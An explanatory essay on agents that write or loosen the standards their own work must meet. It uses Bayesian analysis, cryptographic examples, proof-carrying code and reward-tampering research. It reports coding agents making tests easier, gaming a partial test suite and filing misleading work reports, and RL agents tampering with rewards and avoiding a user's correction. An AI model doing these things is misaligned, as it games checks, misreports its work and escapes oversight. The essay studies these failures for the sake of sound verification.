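# When a system writes or loosens the standard its own output must meet

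## What it means to set one's own standard

A self-set standard is a test, specification, limit or rule that the maker of a piece of work wrote, chose or changed, and put into force for that work without anyone else deciding to. People worried about such standards long before AI. Textbooks on software testing advise programmers against testing their own programs, and the rules for safety-critical software call for verifiers who are independent of the developers. The issue is current because of coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs with little supervision. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the typical arrangement, in which the agent that writes the code also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs, interprets the failures and declares the work ready.

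Suppose a person asks an agent for a function that returns the largest number in a list. The agent writes the function and its only test, which runs the function on the list [5, 3, 7] and checks that the result is not negative. The function starts from 0 and its comparison is reversed, so it returns 0 instead of 7. The test passes because 0 is not negative. The agent truthfully reports that all tests pass, and the person starts using the function.

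The function is the *proposal*, the work submitted for acceptance, and the agent is the *proposer*. The test is the *standard*, which is whatever a proposal must satisfy to be accepted, such as a test, scoring guide, threshold or rule. A *specification* is a standard that states what the work must do, and a *formal specification* states it in logic so that a machine can check it. The *judge*, here just the program that runs the test, applies the standard to the proposal and returns pass or fail. The person is the *overseer*, the party that relies on the verdict to decide whether to use the proposal.

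Later sections also use the *acceptance set* of a standard T, which is the set of all proposals that would pass it, A(T) = {P : P passes T}. For the test above, it contains every function that returns a number that is zero or greater on [5, 3, 7]. That includes the correct function, a function that returns the first item of any list, one that returns the length of the list, one that always returns 1,000, and the broken one that the agent delivered.

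A proposal P that fails a standard T can be made to pass in two ways. The proposer can change P until it lies inside A(T), the set of proposals T accepts, which is what the overseer hopes for. Or T can be replaced by another standard T′ that already accepts P. The replacement is a *relaxation* if T′ accepts everything T does and something more. The agent in the example did not relax its standard, which accepted a wide range of proposals from the start, but it could have.

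### Four powers

Judging a proposal against a standard depends on four powers: drafting the standard, putting it into force, making the proposal, and applying the standard to it. In a school examination, these often belong to four different parties. A teacher drafts the paper, an examination board adopts it, a pupil writes the answers, and a marker grades them. In the list example, the agent holds the first three powers and, if it also starts the test run, the fourth.

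Several recent designs for AI systems separate these powers. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026), a framework for high-risk automated systems, distinguishes the power to request an action from the power to issue the command that carries it out, and notes that the two are the same where software calls the action directly. *ContextNest* (2026), which concerns the documents that AI agents may rely on, separates drafting a document from putting it into force. In its governed mode, the person who writes a version of a document cannot publish it. The programming interface enforces this rule, so even a senior reviewer cannot approve their own text. In its ungoverned mode, one author can write and publish in a single step. The design in *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) lets an agent plan, choose tools and write code, but gives it no way to mark a requirement as satisfied or declare the job finished.

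Of the four, the power to put a standard into force matters most here, because a draft has no effect until somebody adopts it. The failure can then be defined exactly. It has two parts, and it needs both:

1. the proposer's own act fixes or changes the standard in force for its proposal; and
2. the overseer reads the resulting pass as evidence about the proposal.

"Act" includes writing a test, deleting one, lowering a threshold, picking an easier sample of cases, and leaving a case out when nobody else decides what goes in. The second part of the definition excludes harmless conduct. A programmer who writes a quick check while debugging has set her own standard, but if nobody relies on the result, she hasn't misled anyone.

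The definition applies whether or not the proposal is any good. In the study that Sion and April ran on three small software services, the agent's final program passed the hidden tests in all 15 runs, but the agent's own tests had gaps. On one service, the program correctly tied each payment-retry key to the user so that a retried payment would not go through twice, but the agent never tested for this. When the researchers planted a faulty version that tied the key to the login session instead, it passed the agent's tests every time, so passing those tests was poor evidence that the agent's program was correct.

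### Why it needs no dishonesty

The agent with the list may have sensibly reasoned that the largest of three positive numbers cannot be negative, and stopped there. Something similar seems to happen in real work. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave agents 17 programming tasks from finite element analysis, a numerical method engineers use to compute how structures bend and vibrate. One of their two set-ups accepted a submission only if the agent had run at least one program and the latest run had ended without an error. The agent wrote those programs, so it decided how strict the check would be.

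Hamdi and colleagues then compared the submitted code with reference results. Across both set-ups, 249 completed runs failed the comparison, and the researchers reviewed them to find out how the agents' own checks had missed the errors. In 73.1% of the runs, the tests covered too little. In 70.3%, the agent relied on generic consistency checks, such as confirming that a result is not negative, which many wrong answers would also pass. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code. The categories overlap, and the figures are approximate because three language models did the labelling and a fourth had to settle 145 of the 249 cases. The labels record what the checks covered and don't show what the agent intended, but tests that cover too little or contain errors are enough to explain a wrong submission without assuming a motive.

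The sample contains only failed runs, so it cannot show how often an agent's own tests mislead. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents extend software over several stages, gives a rough idea. Of the stages that ended with the agent's own tests passing, 52.7% also passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages.

Errors shared by the code and its tests would occur even with a perfectly conscientious agent. As Sion and April describe it, the agent interprets the request, then derives both the code and the tests from that interpretation. If the interpretation is wrong, the code and tests match each other, but neither matches the request. More effort on the tests does not help as long as it starts from the same misreading.

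### Three failures that look similar

An agent may exploit a weak standard that it cannot change. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data-table component as a reusable library. In 12 of 18 runs, the agents could run a fixed suite of 222 tests but could not read its source. In seven of those 12 runs, they scored 221 or 222 even though parts of the library were missing or unused, because they had put the tested behaviour in the demonstration page where the tests ran. The researchers call the suite honest but partial because a correct library passes every test, but some code that is not the library can pass too.

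That acceptance set was also too wide, but the researchers had fixed its width and could narrow it. They did something close to this by hand when they disabled the idle library code and saw that the scores did not drop. Had they added such a check to the suite, it would have stayed there. When a system sets its own standard, the overseer has no fixed standard to tighten in this way. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (Guo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction in its study of agents that repeatedly rewrite both a game-playing program and its tests. According to the paper, earlier work on the exploitation of tests assumed that the tests stay fixed, whereas these agents rewrite them. The paper adds that this requires no explicit cheating, since an agent that simply tries to raise its score on its own tests may find that the easiest way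 is to make the test cases easier.

*Self-grading* is a separate problem, in which the proposer applies the standard to its own proposal, whoever wrote the standard. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models judge answers against criteria that other people had written and that a program could verify, such as "no commas". When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if it was their own. Most judges showed this bias on programming problems, but it was statistically clear for only two on instruction-following tasks. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports no such bias under a fixed scoring guide, but it used only one model from each of two families, too few to rule out the bias in general.

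Using a different judge corrects the bias in self-grading, however large that bias is. But it doesn't help with the list function, because 0 passes the test "not negative" even when the judge is impartial.

The last of the three is a false report of the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code-checking tool, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported that everything was clean. Those lines showed only that the tool had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Of the 339 inaccurate claims that Yang and colleagues classified, 21 misreported the outcome of a check. They do not establish whether any agent meant to deceive, so "falsified" may be too strong a word for some of these claims. An auditor can catch a false report by comparing it with the log, but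 in the list example the report and the log agree because the test did pass.

Research on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, has drawn very similar distinctions. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) separates tampering with the function that computes the reward from tampering with the information that reaches that function, and both from gaming the function as it stands. The match with self-set standards is imperfect, because tampering in the paper's sense breaks a condition the designer was counting on, such as the agent leaving the reward program alone. An agent that sets its own standard may have broken no such condition, since the overseer often asked it to write the tests.

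### Hard cases

Many programmers write their tests before the code, which prevents them from fitting a test to a program that already exists. The standard is still self-set if the programmer alone decided on the tests and her team accepts the code because it passes them, regardless of when she wrote them. Suppose she takes "largest" to mean largest in absolute value. Her test expects −9 from the list [−9, 4] and her code returns −9, so the test passes even though the team wanted 4. She can also edit the test halfway through, unless something stops her. If a colleague reads and adopts the tests before she starts on the code, the case falls outside the definition, even though she drafted every line. The colleague may still miss her misreading.

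A student who picks one essay question out of five is choosing within limits that the examiner set. The examiner wrote all five questions and the marking criteria, and decided in advance that a good answer to any of the questions would do. The standard is therefore "answer one of these five well". Its acceptance set is the union A(T₁) ∪ … ∪ A(T₅), and nothing the student does makes that union larger. If one of the five is much too easy, the examiner is responsible for that weakness and can remove it next year. A student who invents his own question and answers it without anyone's approval has set part of the standard himself, even if the marking criteria remain the examiner's.

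The case that matters most for AI is an agent drafting a standard that a person then approves. Sion and April propose a version of this called a Verification Contract, which lists what someone must demonstrate for each requirement before the software is released. An agent may draft the contract, but it must be on the verifying side, not the building side. A human approves the contract before any code exists, and it records anything unclear in the original request as an open question. By the definition, this standard is not self-set, because another party's decision put it into force. That would be true even if the builder had written the draft. It is unknown how well people would make that decision. In the experiment, the verifiers worked directly from the specification, and nobody drafted or approved a contract.

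For the approval to be a real decision, the approver must also be able to refuse and have some idea of what the standard would let through. A proposer that cannot approve anything may still have an *influence channel*, a way to shape what the authorised person approves, such as the draft's wording or choice of examples. This influence is a matter of degree, and the definition does not settle how much is too much. But if a person approves every draft unread, it seems more accurate to call the standard self-set, even if the approvals are on record.

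## Why passing a self-set standard proves little

Before an overseer looks at any test result, she usually has a rough idea of how often a given proposer's work is good. A pass should make her more confident than that, but how much more depends on how often bad work would have passed too. The case against relying on self-set standards has three premises:

1. A pass is evidence for a proposal only so far as bad proposals pass less often than good ones.
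2. A proposer that shapes the standard can make its bad proposals pass, either on purpose or because one misconception shapes both the work and the test.
3. The overseer sees only the pass.

The pass should therefore change the overseer's opinion of the work only a little. This doesn't mean the work is bad. If she had good reason to trust the proposer before the test, she still has it afterwards.

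Premise 1 follows from ordinary probability theory. If good and bad proposals all pass a test, then passing it gives no information about whether a proposal is good, however difficult the test looks.

Premise 2 needs little further support, since an agent can make its test cases easier or base both the code and the tests on the same misreading. For example, suppose a hotel asks an agent for a function that counts the nights in a booking, and the agent counts the dates instead. For a stay from 3 May to 7 May, the function returns 5, which matches the test's expected value, but the guest stays only four nights. The agent could write fifty more tests, covering leap years and stays over New Year, without catching the error, because it would work out every expected value in the same way.

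Premise 3 is a simplification, because most overseers know something else about the work and many could open the test file. But the premise is nearly true when an agent delivers more code than anyone has time to read.

The premises don't fully support the conclusion. Premise 2 is that a proposer *can* make bad work pass, but the conclusion holds only if bad work *often* passes. How often it passes is a question of fact.

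### The argument in numbers

Suppose that 70% of a proposer's work is good. An outside test, written by someone else, passes 95% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. A self-set test also passes 95% of the good ones, but it passes 90% of the bad ones. These figures are invented. For 1,000 proposals, they give the following results:

| | Outside test | Self-set test |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals that pass (of 700) | 665 | 665 |
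| Bad proposals that pass (of 300) | 30 | 270 |
| All passes | 695 | 935 |
| Share of passes that are good | 96% | 71% |

The last row gives how confident the overseer should be after seeing a pass. For the outside test, this is (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10), or about 0.957. For the self-set test, 0.90 replaces 0.10, and the result is about 0.711. A pass on the outside test therefore raises her confidence from 70% to 96%, while a pass on the self-set test raises it only to 71%.

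By Bayes' theorem, the odds after a pass equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio between the two pass rates. The odds start at 7 to 3. A pass on the outside test multiplies them by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, and a pass on the self-set test multiplies them by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06.

A long list of passes may not help much more than a single pass. If the overseer saw ten passes with a ratio of 1.06 each, and the ten tests were independent, she could raise her confidence from 70% to about 80%, still well short of what one outside test achieves. But tests that one agent derived from one reading of the request are not independent, and in the hotel example the fiftieth pass adds no evidence beyond the first.

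A failure is a little more informative than a pass here. Of the 65 proposals that fail the self-set test, 35 are good, so a failure should lower the overseer's confidence from 70% to 54%. This is one reason programmers find their own tests useful while they work. The overseer learns less from such tests because she mostly sees work that has passed.

The FeatureArc results described earlier suggest that a ratio as low as 1.06 is plausible. If we count output as good when it passes that benchmark's hidden tests, the pass rates imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. This is only one benchmark, and a different task or a more careful agent could give a much higher ratio.

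### A limit on every acceptance rule

Perhaps a cleverer overseer could get more out of the same evidence, for example by accepting only some of the proposals that pass. Guo and colleagues give a bound on how well any such rule can do. They consider a gate, which is a rule that accepts or rejects each new version of a program using only evidence that the agent can also see. Let α be the probability that the gate rejects a good candidate, and β the probability that it accepts a bad one. (In their setting, a good candidate is one that performs no worse than the version already in use.) Then

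α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋).

Here P₊ is the probability distribution of the evidence when the candidate is good, and P₋ is its distribution when the candidate is bad. TV is the total variation distance between the two. It is the largest difference between good and bad candidates in the probability of any single event the gate could observe, such as "the test passed" or "the log contains a warning". It is 0 if good and bad candidates produce evidence with exactly the same probabilities, and 1 if the evidence is always enough to tell them apart.

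Any gate accepts when the evidence falls in some set E and rejects otherwise. Its false rejection rate is α = 1 − P₊(E), and its false acceptance rate is β = P₋(E). Their sum is 1 − [P₊(E) − P₋(E)]. By definition, the bracketed difference cannot exceed the total variation distance between P₊ and P₋, so α + β is at least 1 minus that distance.

In the worked example, the overseer sees only "pass" or "fail", so the distance is the difference between the two pass rates. For the outside test, it is 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, and the two error rates must add up to at least 0.15. Accepting whatever passes reaches that limit, with 5% false rejections and 10% false acceptances. For the self-set test, the distance is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and the error rates must add up to at least 0.95, so at least one of them must be 47.5% or more.

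If the overseer relies on the self-set test, she must either accept a lot of bad work or reject a lot of good work. If she accepts everything that passes, she accepts 90% of the bad work. She could cut that to 10%, the same rate as with the outside test, by accepting a random one in nine of the passing proposals, but she would then reject 89% of the good work.

The inequality is much older than AI agents. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) presents the same limit as part of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about tests that choose between two hypotheses. By the lemma, every such test has a positive probability of error unless the two distributions have essentially no outcomes in common. *DOCTOR* (2021), a paper on detecting classifier mistakes, proves that the two error probabilities of the best possible test add up to exactly 1 minus the distance, so the bound cannot be tightened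 without further assumptions.

The result applies to the outside test too, so it cannot by itself show that anything is wrong with self-set standards. The self-set test is weak because the distance is small, which the example simply assumed. Guo and colleagues call the limit conditional. If good and bad candidates are hard to tell apart from the evidence that the agent can see, no gate that relies on this evidence alone can keep both errors small. The researchers say this doesn't make such evidence uninformative in every case. Nor does it show that their own remedy, a sealed audit that the agent can neither write nor see, is the smallest or the only one that would work.

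They add that further evidence helps only to the extent that it separates good candidates from bad ones in ways that matter once the program is in use. A second set of tests based on the same misreading would not change the distance. The 0.95 in the example applies only if the overseer sees nothing but a pass or fail result. If she also read the program, the distance could grow but not shrink.

### A prover that chooses its own challenge

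The difference between setting one's own test and facing someone else's can be calculated exactly for a cryptographic protocol due to Schnorr. The protocol lets a *prover* convince a *verifier* that it knows a secret number without revealing the number. The numbers used in practice are enormous, but small ones show how it works.

Take p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and y = 13. All multiplication is modulo 23, so that only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The powers of 2 then repeat every 11 steps. The secret is the number x for which 2ˣ leaves the remainder 13. Everyone knows p, q, g and y, but only an honest prover knows x. The protocol has three steps:

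1. The prover picks a random number r from 0 to 10 and sends R = gʳ.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge c from 0 to 10 and sends it to the prover.
3. The prover sends back s = r + cx, reduced modulo 11. The verifier accepts if gˢ = R·yᶜ.

Now suppose the prover does not know the secret but may choose the challenge. It first picks c = 3 and s = 5, then looks for an R that fits. The left side of the check is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9 when divided by 23. On the right side, 13³ = 2,197 leaves 12. R × 12 must therefore leave 9, and R = 18 works because 18 × 12 = 216 = 9 × 23 + 9. The prover sends R = 18, c = 3 and s = 5, and the verifier's check succeeds. The same method works for any c and s, so this prover passes every time without knowing the secret.

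If the verifier picks the challenge at random after receiving R = 18, the prepared answer works only when the challenge is 3, which happens 1 time in 11. For a challenge of 4, the right answer would be 1, and the prover has no way to know that. Damgård (2010), in *On Σ-protocols*, explains why a cheat cannot prepare for two challenges. Someone who could answer both 3 and 4 for the same R would know that 2⁵ = R·13³ and 2¹ = R·13⁴. Dividing the first equation by the second gives 2⁴ = 13⁻¹, so 13 = 2⁻⁴. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so 2⁻⁴ = 2⁷ and the secret is 7. Anyone who can answer two challenges can therefore work out the secret, so a prover who can't work it out can prepare for at most one.

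With numbers this small, anyone could find the secret by trying all 11 possibilities. Trying every possibility is infeasible in the groups that cryptographers use. *Privacy and zero-knowledge proofs* (2023), a set of MIT course notes, puts the chance of cheating successfully in those groups at roughly 1/q, or about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. According to the notes, the protocol depends critically on the prover not knowing the challenge in advance.

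The bound on gates applies here too. Damgård points out that if someone picks c and s at random and computes R to fit, the resulting conversation has exactly the same probability distribution as a real one between an honest prover and an honest verifier, so the total variation distance between them is 0. An overseer who sees only the three numbers 18, 3 and 5 therefore has error rates that add up to at least 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. When the verifier picks the challenge, those who know the secret always pass and those who don't pass 1 time in 11. The distance rises to 10/11, and the lower bound on the sum of the error rates falls to 1/11. The final check uses the same equation in both cases. The only differences are who chose the challenge and whether the prover knew it before committing to R.

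The prover controls the challenge but not the equation, and control of that one part of the standard is enough to make the check worthless. In the hotel example, the agent could write the program first and then a test to match. The cheating prover instead settles on the challenge first and then builds a proposal to match, so a rule that the standard must come before the work would not have stopped it.

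Something like this has happened in deployed software. In June 2025, the security firm zkSecurity found a flaw in a program on the Solana blockchain that checks proofs about encrypted transfers. Its report, *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program*, describes a type of proof in which the prover legitimately supplies part of the challenge. The random numbers come from a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, of everything the prover has sent so far, rather than from a live verifier. This forces the prover to commit to its choices before it learns the numbers. The program left the prover's part of the challenge out of the hash, so a dishonest prover could wait for a later random number and then pick its part to fit.

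The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) reports that engineers confirmed the program would accept arbitrary forged proofs, and that they disabled it. Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. zkSecurity describes the repair as one line of code that added the missing value to the hash. The prover still supplies part of the challenge under the repaired design, but it has to commit to that part too early to exploit it.

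### An untrusted proposer with an outside standard

If a pass is weak evidence because the proposer controls the standard, then a pass should still be good evidence when the proposer does everything except set the standard. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes a system like this, designed to run programs from untrusted sources inside a sensitive environment, such as the core of an operating system.

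The party that will run the program, called the code consumer, first publishes a safety policy stating which operations the program may perform and what must be true before it starts and after it finishes. The code producer then writes the program and attaches a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The consumer uses the policy and the code to compute a logical formula called the verification condition. If the formula is true, the program is safe. The consumer checks that the attached proof proves this formula, and runs the program only if it does.

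The check is just as reliable when the producer is careless or hostile. If somebody tampers with the program or the proof, either the check fails or the altered program still obeys the policy. The consumer does not need to know who wrote the program, and relies only on the policy and a small proof checker.

The producer even writes part of the formula. For each loop in the program, it supplies an invariant, a statement that holds every time the loop repeats. This doesn't let the producer set its own standard, because the formula requires the invariant to hold when the loop begins, remain true after each round, and lead to the final condition that the consumer demands. A false invariant fails the first or second requirement, and one that is too weak fails the second or third. A bad invariant therefore leaves the producer without a proof, whereas a bad test would have let it pass easily.

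The consumer also has little work to do. Finding a proof can be slow and may need a person's help, but the producer does that once, in advance, and checking the finished proof is quick. So whoever receives the work can set the standard without redoing the proposer's work, at least where a machine can check the result.

An outside standard can still be weak. In Necula's main example, a program adds up the integers in a list. The policy requires it to read only from permitted parts of memory and, if it finishes, to return an integer. A program that returned 0 for every list would satisfy that policy. This is less of a problem than for the overseer in the earlier examples, because the consumer wrote the policy to ensure memory safety and knows it covers nothing else. A consumer who also wanted the right total would have to add that to the policy.

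### Hard tests from the proposer

A proposer may write a stricter test than anyone else would. The person who built a program often knows best where it is fragile, and a conscientious programmer tests those places first. If her tests pass only 10% of her bad work, a pass should raise the overseer's confidence to 96%, the same as with the outside test. This is consistent with the argument, because who wrote the test matters only insofar as it affects how often bad work passes.

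But an overseer who sees only the pass doesn't know whether the test was strict or lax. Suppose half of all self-set tests are strict and pass 10% of bad work, and the other half are lax and pass 90%. On average, half of the bad work passes, and a pass should raise her confidence in the work from 70% to 82%. That is a real gain, and a pass should move her "little" only where lax tests are common.

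The 82% is probably too high, though, because it assumes that strict tests are equally likely to accompany good and bad work. That assumption fails when the work and the tests share a misconception, because the tests are then lax on exactly the proposals that are wrong. The agent in the hotel example may write tests that catch nearly every mistake in other people's programs but miss its own. If the overseer judged those tests by how well they catch other people's mistakes, she would trust them too much.

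Letting the proposer choose the test can do similar damage even when every available test is strict. Suppose there are ten tests, each of which passes 95% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones, independently of the others. The proposer runs all ten and reports one that its work passed. A bad proposal fails all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65% of bad proposals will pass at least one, as will nearly all good ones. The overseer's confidence that the proposal is good should then rise from 70% to only 78%. If she had picked one of the tests herself, a pass would have justified 96%. Real tests overlap, which makes the effect smaller, but the choice still helps the proposer unless all ten tests catch exactly the same faults.

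### An overseer who reads the standard

The other objection, to premise 3, is that the overseer may be able to see the test as well as the result. If she reads a self-set test and finds it demanding, a pass can be strong evidence, and it would be silly to dismiss that evidence because the system wrote the test.

This seems right, but the strength of the evidence now depends on how well she appraises the test. With the same proposals and the same mixture of strict and lax tests, if she can always tell the two kinds apart by reading them, a pass should raise her confidence to 96% for the strict tests and 71% for the lax ones. If she misjudges one test in five, the figures become about 90% for the tests she considers strict and 75% for those she considers lax. If she can only guess, the figure returns to 82% for all of them.

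She also has to know what to look for when she reads the tests. The test "not negative" is obviously weak, but the hotel tests look thorough, and reading them for thoroughness would only increase her confidence. To find the mistake, she has to compare an expected value with what she wanted, and notice that a guest who arrives on 3 May and leaves on 7 May should pay for four nights. She can do this because she knows what she asked for, and the agent's tests did not include that knowledge.

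In some cases a machine might do this appraisal. Necula's plans for future work include proofs about policies themselves, such as a proof that all code that respects its data types also respects the limits on memory. He writes that if a consumer could easily check such proofs, untrusted users could safely define safety policies. The producer would propose its own policy T′ and prove that its acceptance set A(T′) lies inside A(T), where T is the consumer's policy. Any program that passed T′ would then satisfy T, no matter who wrote T′ or why. Necula regarded this as an open problem because he knew of no general procedure for checking such proofs in the logical framework he was using. The consumer would also need its own T for the producer's policy to meet.

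## When an agent gains by shaping the standard it learns

If the same misreading affects both a program and its tests, bad work can pass without anyone benefiting. But a proposer that is rewarded for meeting a standard it can influence has a reason to make that standard easy to meet. Its overseer should therefore expect lax standards more often than carelessness alone would produce them.

Researchers have analysed this problem in detail for reinforcement learning, where the standard is the *reward function*. This function scores the agent's behaviour rather than passing or failing it, and the agent tries to maximise its score. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand, so developers often have the agent learn one from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) considers agents that learn a reward function and maximise it at the same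 time. When such an agent asks people what they want, their answers also determine how much reward it can earn, so it gains if they give an answer that is easy to satisfy.

### The child who asks a parent

In the paper's main example, a child is choosing between banking and medicine. It will ask one parent and adopt the answer as its goal. Let B be the reward function for becoming a banker and D the one for becoming a doctor. B is easier to satisfy, so the child gets a reward of 10 if it adopts B and 1 if it adopts D. Neither parent lies, and the child cannot change what either would say. It only chooses whom to ask, and the reward it can expect from that choice depends on what it believes each parent would say.

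Suppose the child knows that its parents agree, but thinks they are equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor". Asking either parent then reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *uninfluenceable*, because the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. The agent's actions affect how much it learns about those facts, but not what they are.

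In the paper's notation, a complete history h is everything the agent did and observed, and the learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R after that history. The agent starts with a prior ξ, which is the probability it assigns to each possible environment μ. The process is uninfluenceable if some rule η links reward functions directly to environments, so that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ),

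where the sum runs over all environments μ. The history appears on the right only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. In the example, η assigns B to the world where both parents say "banker" and D to the world where both say "doctor".

Now suppose the parents answer independently, and each is equally likely to name either career. The child has an even chance of B whichever parent it asks. Armstrong and colleagues call this process *unriggable*, because no policy (a rule for choosing actions) changes the reward function that the agent can expect to learn. To state this exactly, let e(h) = Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, each weighted by its probability. The process is unriggable if, from any point g that the agent may have reached, the sum over complete histories

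Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Here it equals ½B + ½D for both parents.

This process is still influenceable. No rule η can assign a reward function to the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child that hears "banker" from its mother adopts B for certain, whatever its father would say, so η would have to assign B to this world. But a child that hears "doctor" from its father adopts D for certain, so η would also have to assign D. Which parent the child asks therefore decides its career in this world, but the child cannot exploit this because it does not know which world it is in.

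If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", the learning process is riggable. The expected reward function is B if the child asks its mother and D if it asks its father, so a child that maximises its reward asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues remark that this is not really learning, since the child picks its career by picking whom to ask. B is then a self-set standard, even though the child did not write any of it and both parents would have answered honestly.

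### Unriggable processes can still go wrong

In an unriggable process, the agent cannot shift the average standard, but it may still be able to mismatch the standard and the circumstances. In another example from the paper, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded when its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions without swapping the colours, so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half whether it swaps or not, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent's best policy is to swap the reward functions and then lose.

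Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An agent's actions can change what evidence it sees, but its later beliefs about the environment, averaged over all the evidence it might see, must equal its present beliefs. So if the reward function depends only on the environment, the agent's actions cannot change the average of the reward functions it might learn.

The converse holds only in part. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, and so the same best policies. For the parents who answer independently, the counterpart assigns the reward function 3⁄2 B − ½ D to the world in which both say "banker", which is not what either parent meant. The theorem also covers the chess agent, so swapping and losing is the best policy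 under some uninfluenceable process too, which shows that a standard the agent cannot influence can still be the wrong one.

### Accepting a certain loss

Suppose again that the child knows its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", but now asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever reward function the child adopts. Under B, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10. Under D, the scores are 0 and 1, so asking the father is better under either function. The child still asks its mother, because it then adopts B and scores 9, whereas asking its father would make it adopt D and score 1.

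Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises its reward under an unriggable process never accepts a loss of this kind. Some riggable processes don't lead to one either. But they show that, for any riggable process, the candidate reward functions can be replaced, without changing the structure of the process, so that the best policy is certain to do worse than some alternative under all the new functions.

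They propose using the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. In their example, people tell an agent to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour's time, so the agent can write its own. If people instead tell it to maximise whatever would have been there had it never been switched on, it gains nothing by writing a message, because its message is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained. The same method makes any learning process ρ uninfluenceable. For each environment, the designer works out which histories the default policy would produce and averages the reward functions that ρ would give for them.

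Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small grid containing a father, a mother, some money and a stethoscope. Reaching the money earns a reward of 10 under B, reaching the stethoscope earns 1 under D, and each move subtracts 0.1. An agent that has asked neither parent uses ½B + ½D as its reward. The default policy was to walk to the mother, so the researchers counted her answer as correct. The table compares the counterfactual agent with a standard agent that adopts the first answer it gets.

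| What the parents would say | Counterfactual agent | Standard agent, by its own reward function | Standard agent, by the mother's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both "doctor" | 0.9 | 4.9 | −0.1 |
| Each equally likely to say either | 5.0 | 5.2 | 2.45 |
| Both the same, but unknown | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the standard agent wastes four moves asking the mother, even though it already knows her answer, because only an actual answer gives it B. When both would say "doctor", it avoids asking and takes the money, which is worth 10 under half of its mixed reward function and nothing under the correct one. When the answers are independent, it asks the father because he is closer.

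The 2.45 depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as the authority, and choosing the father would have given a different result. The case where both parents say "doctor" is stronger evidence, because the agent avoids an answer they agree on. It also scores 4.9 by its own measure but −0.1 by the correct one.

### Tampering with a reward function in use

Everitt and colleagues start from a reward function that already runs as a program, which people can update and the agent may also be able to alter. They analyse the problem with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the ordinary case, the agent's action affects the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. If the agent can alter its reward function, the diagram gains another path, from the action to the next reward function and then to the reward. People care about the state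 of the world and rarely about the reward function itself, so they want the agent to earn reward only by affecting that state.

If a diagram has no such route, the agent has nothing to gain from tampering. If it has one, the agent may have something to gain, but not if the reward function already gives the maximum everywhere. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) goes further and argues that tampering is the only rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. It accepts that a simpler agent may merely associate high reward with actions that satisfy people. A diagram cannot show how closely a given agent resembles either of these.

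Everitt and colleagues use a grid world to illustrate tampering. An agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. People want it to earn +1 for each diamond there and −1 for each rock, but by mistake the reward function starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent passes the square where the user stands, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent flip the signs of the rewards itself. An ordinary reward-maximising agent does best by making both values +1 and then collecting both rocks and diamonds.

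The remedy, which the researchers credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, changes one index in what the agent maximises. Let Sₜ be the state of the world at a future time t, and Θₜ the reward function in force then. An ordinary agent choosing an action at time k maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ). Under *current-reward-function optimisation*, it maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it scores every future state by the reward function it has now. The agent no longer gains by making rocks valuable tomorrow, because it values tomorrow's rocks by today's function.

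How such an agent treats the user depends on how it plans. If it takes into account that a new reward function would change its later actions, it avoids the user, whose correction would stop it from gathering rocks, and carries on with the wrong task. If it instead plans as though it would always follow its present function, even though it will follow whichever function is in force, it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction. It therefore does not walk around the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds.

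Both results rest on assumptions that can fail. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties could read the function, for example, the agent might gain by changing it to look more cooperative. The reward must also depend only on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force.

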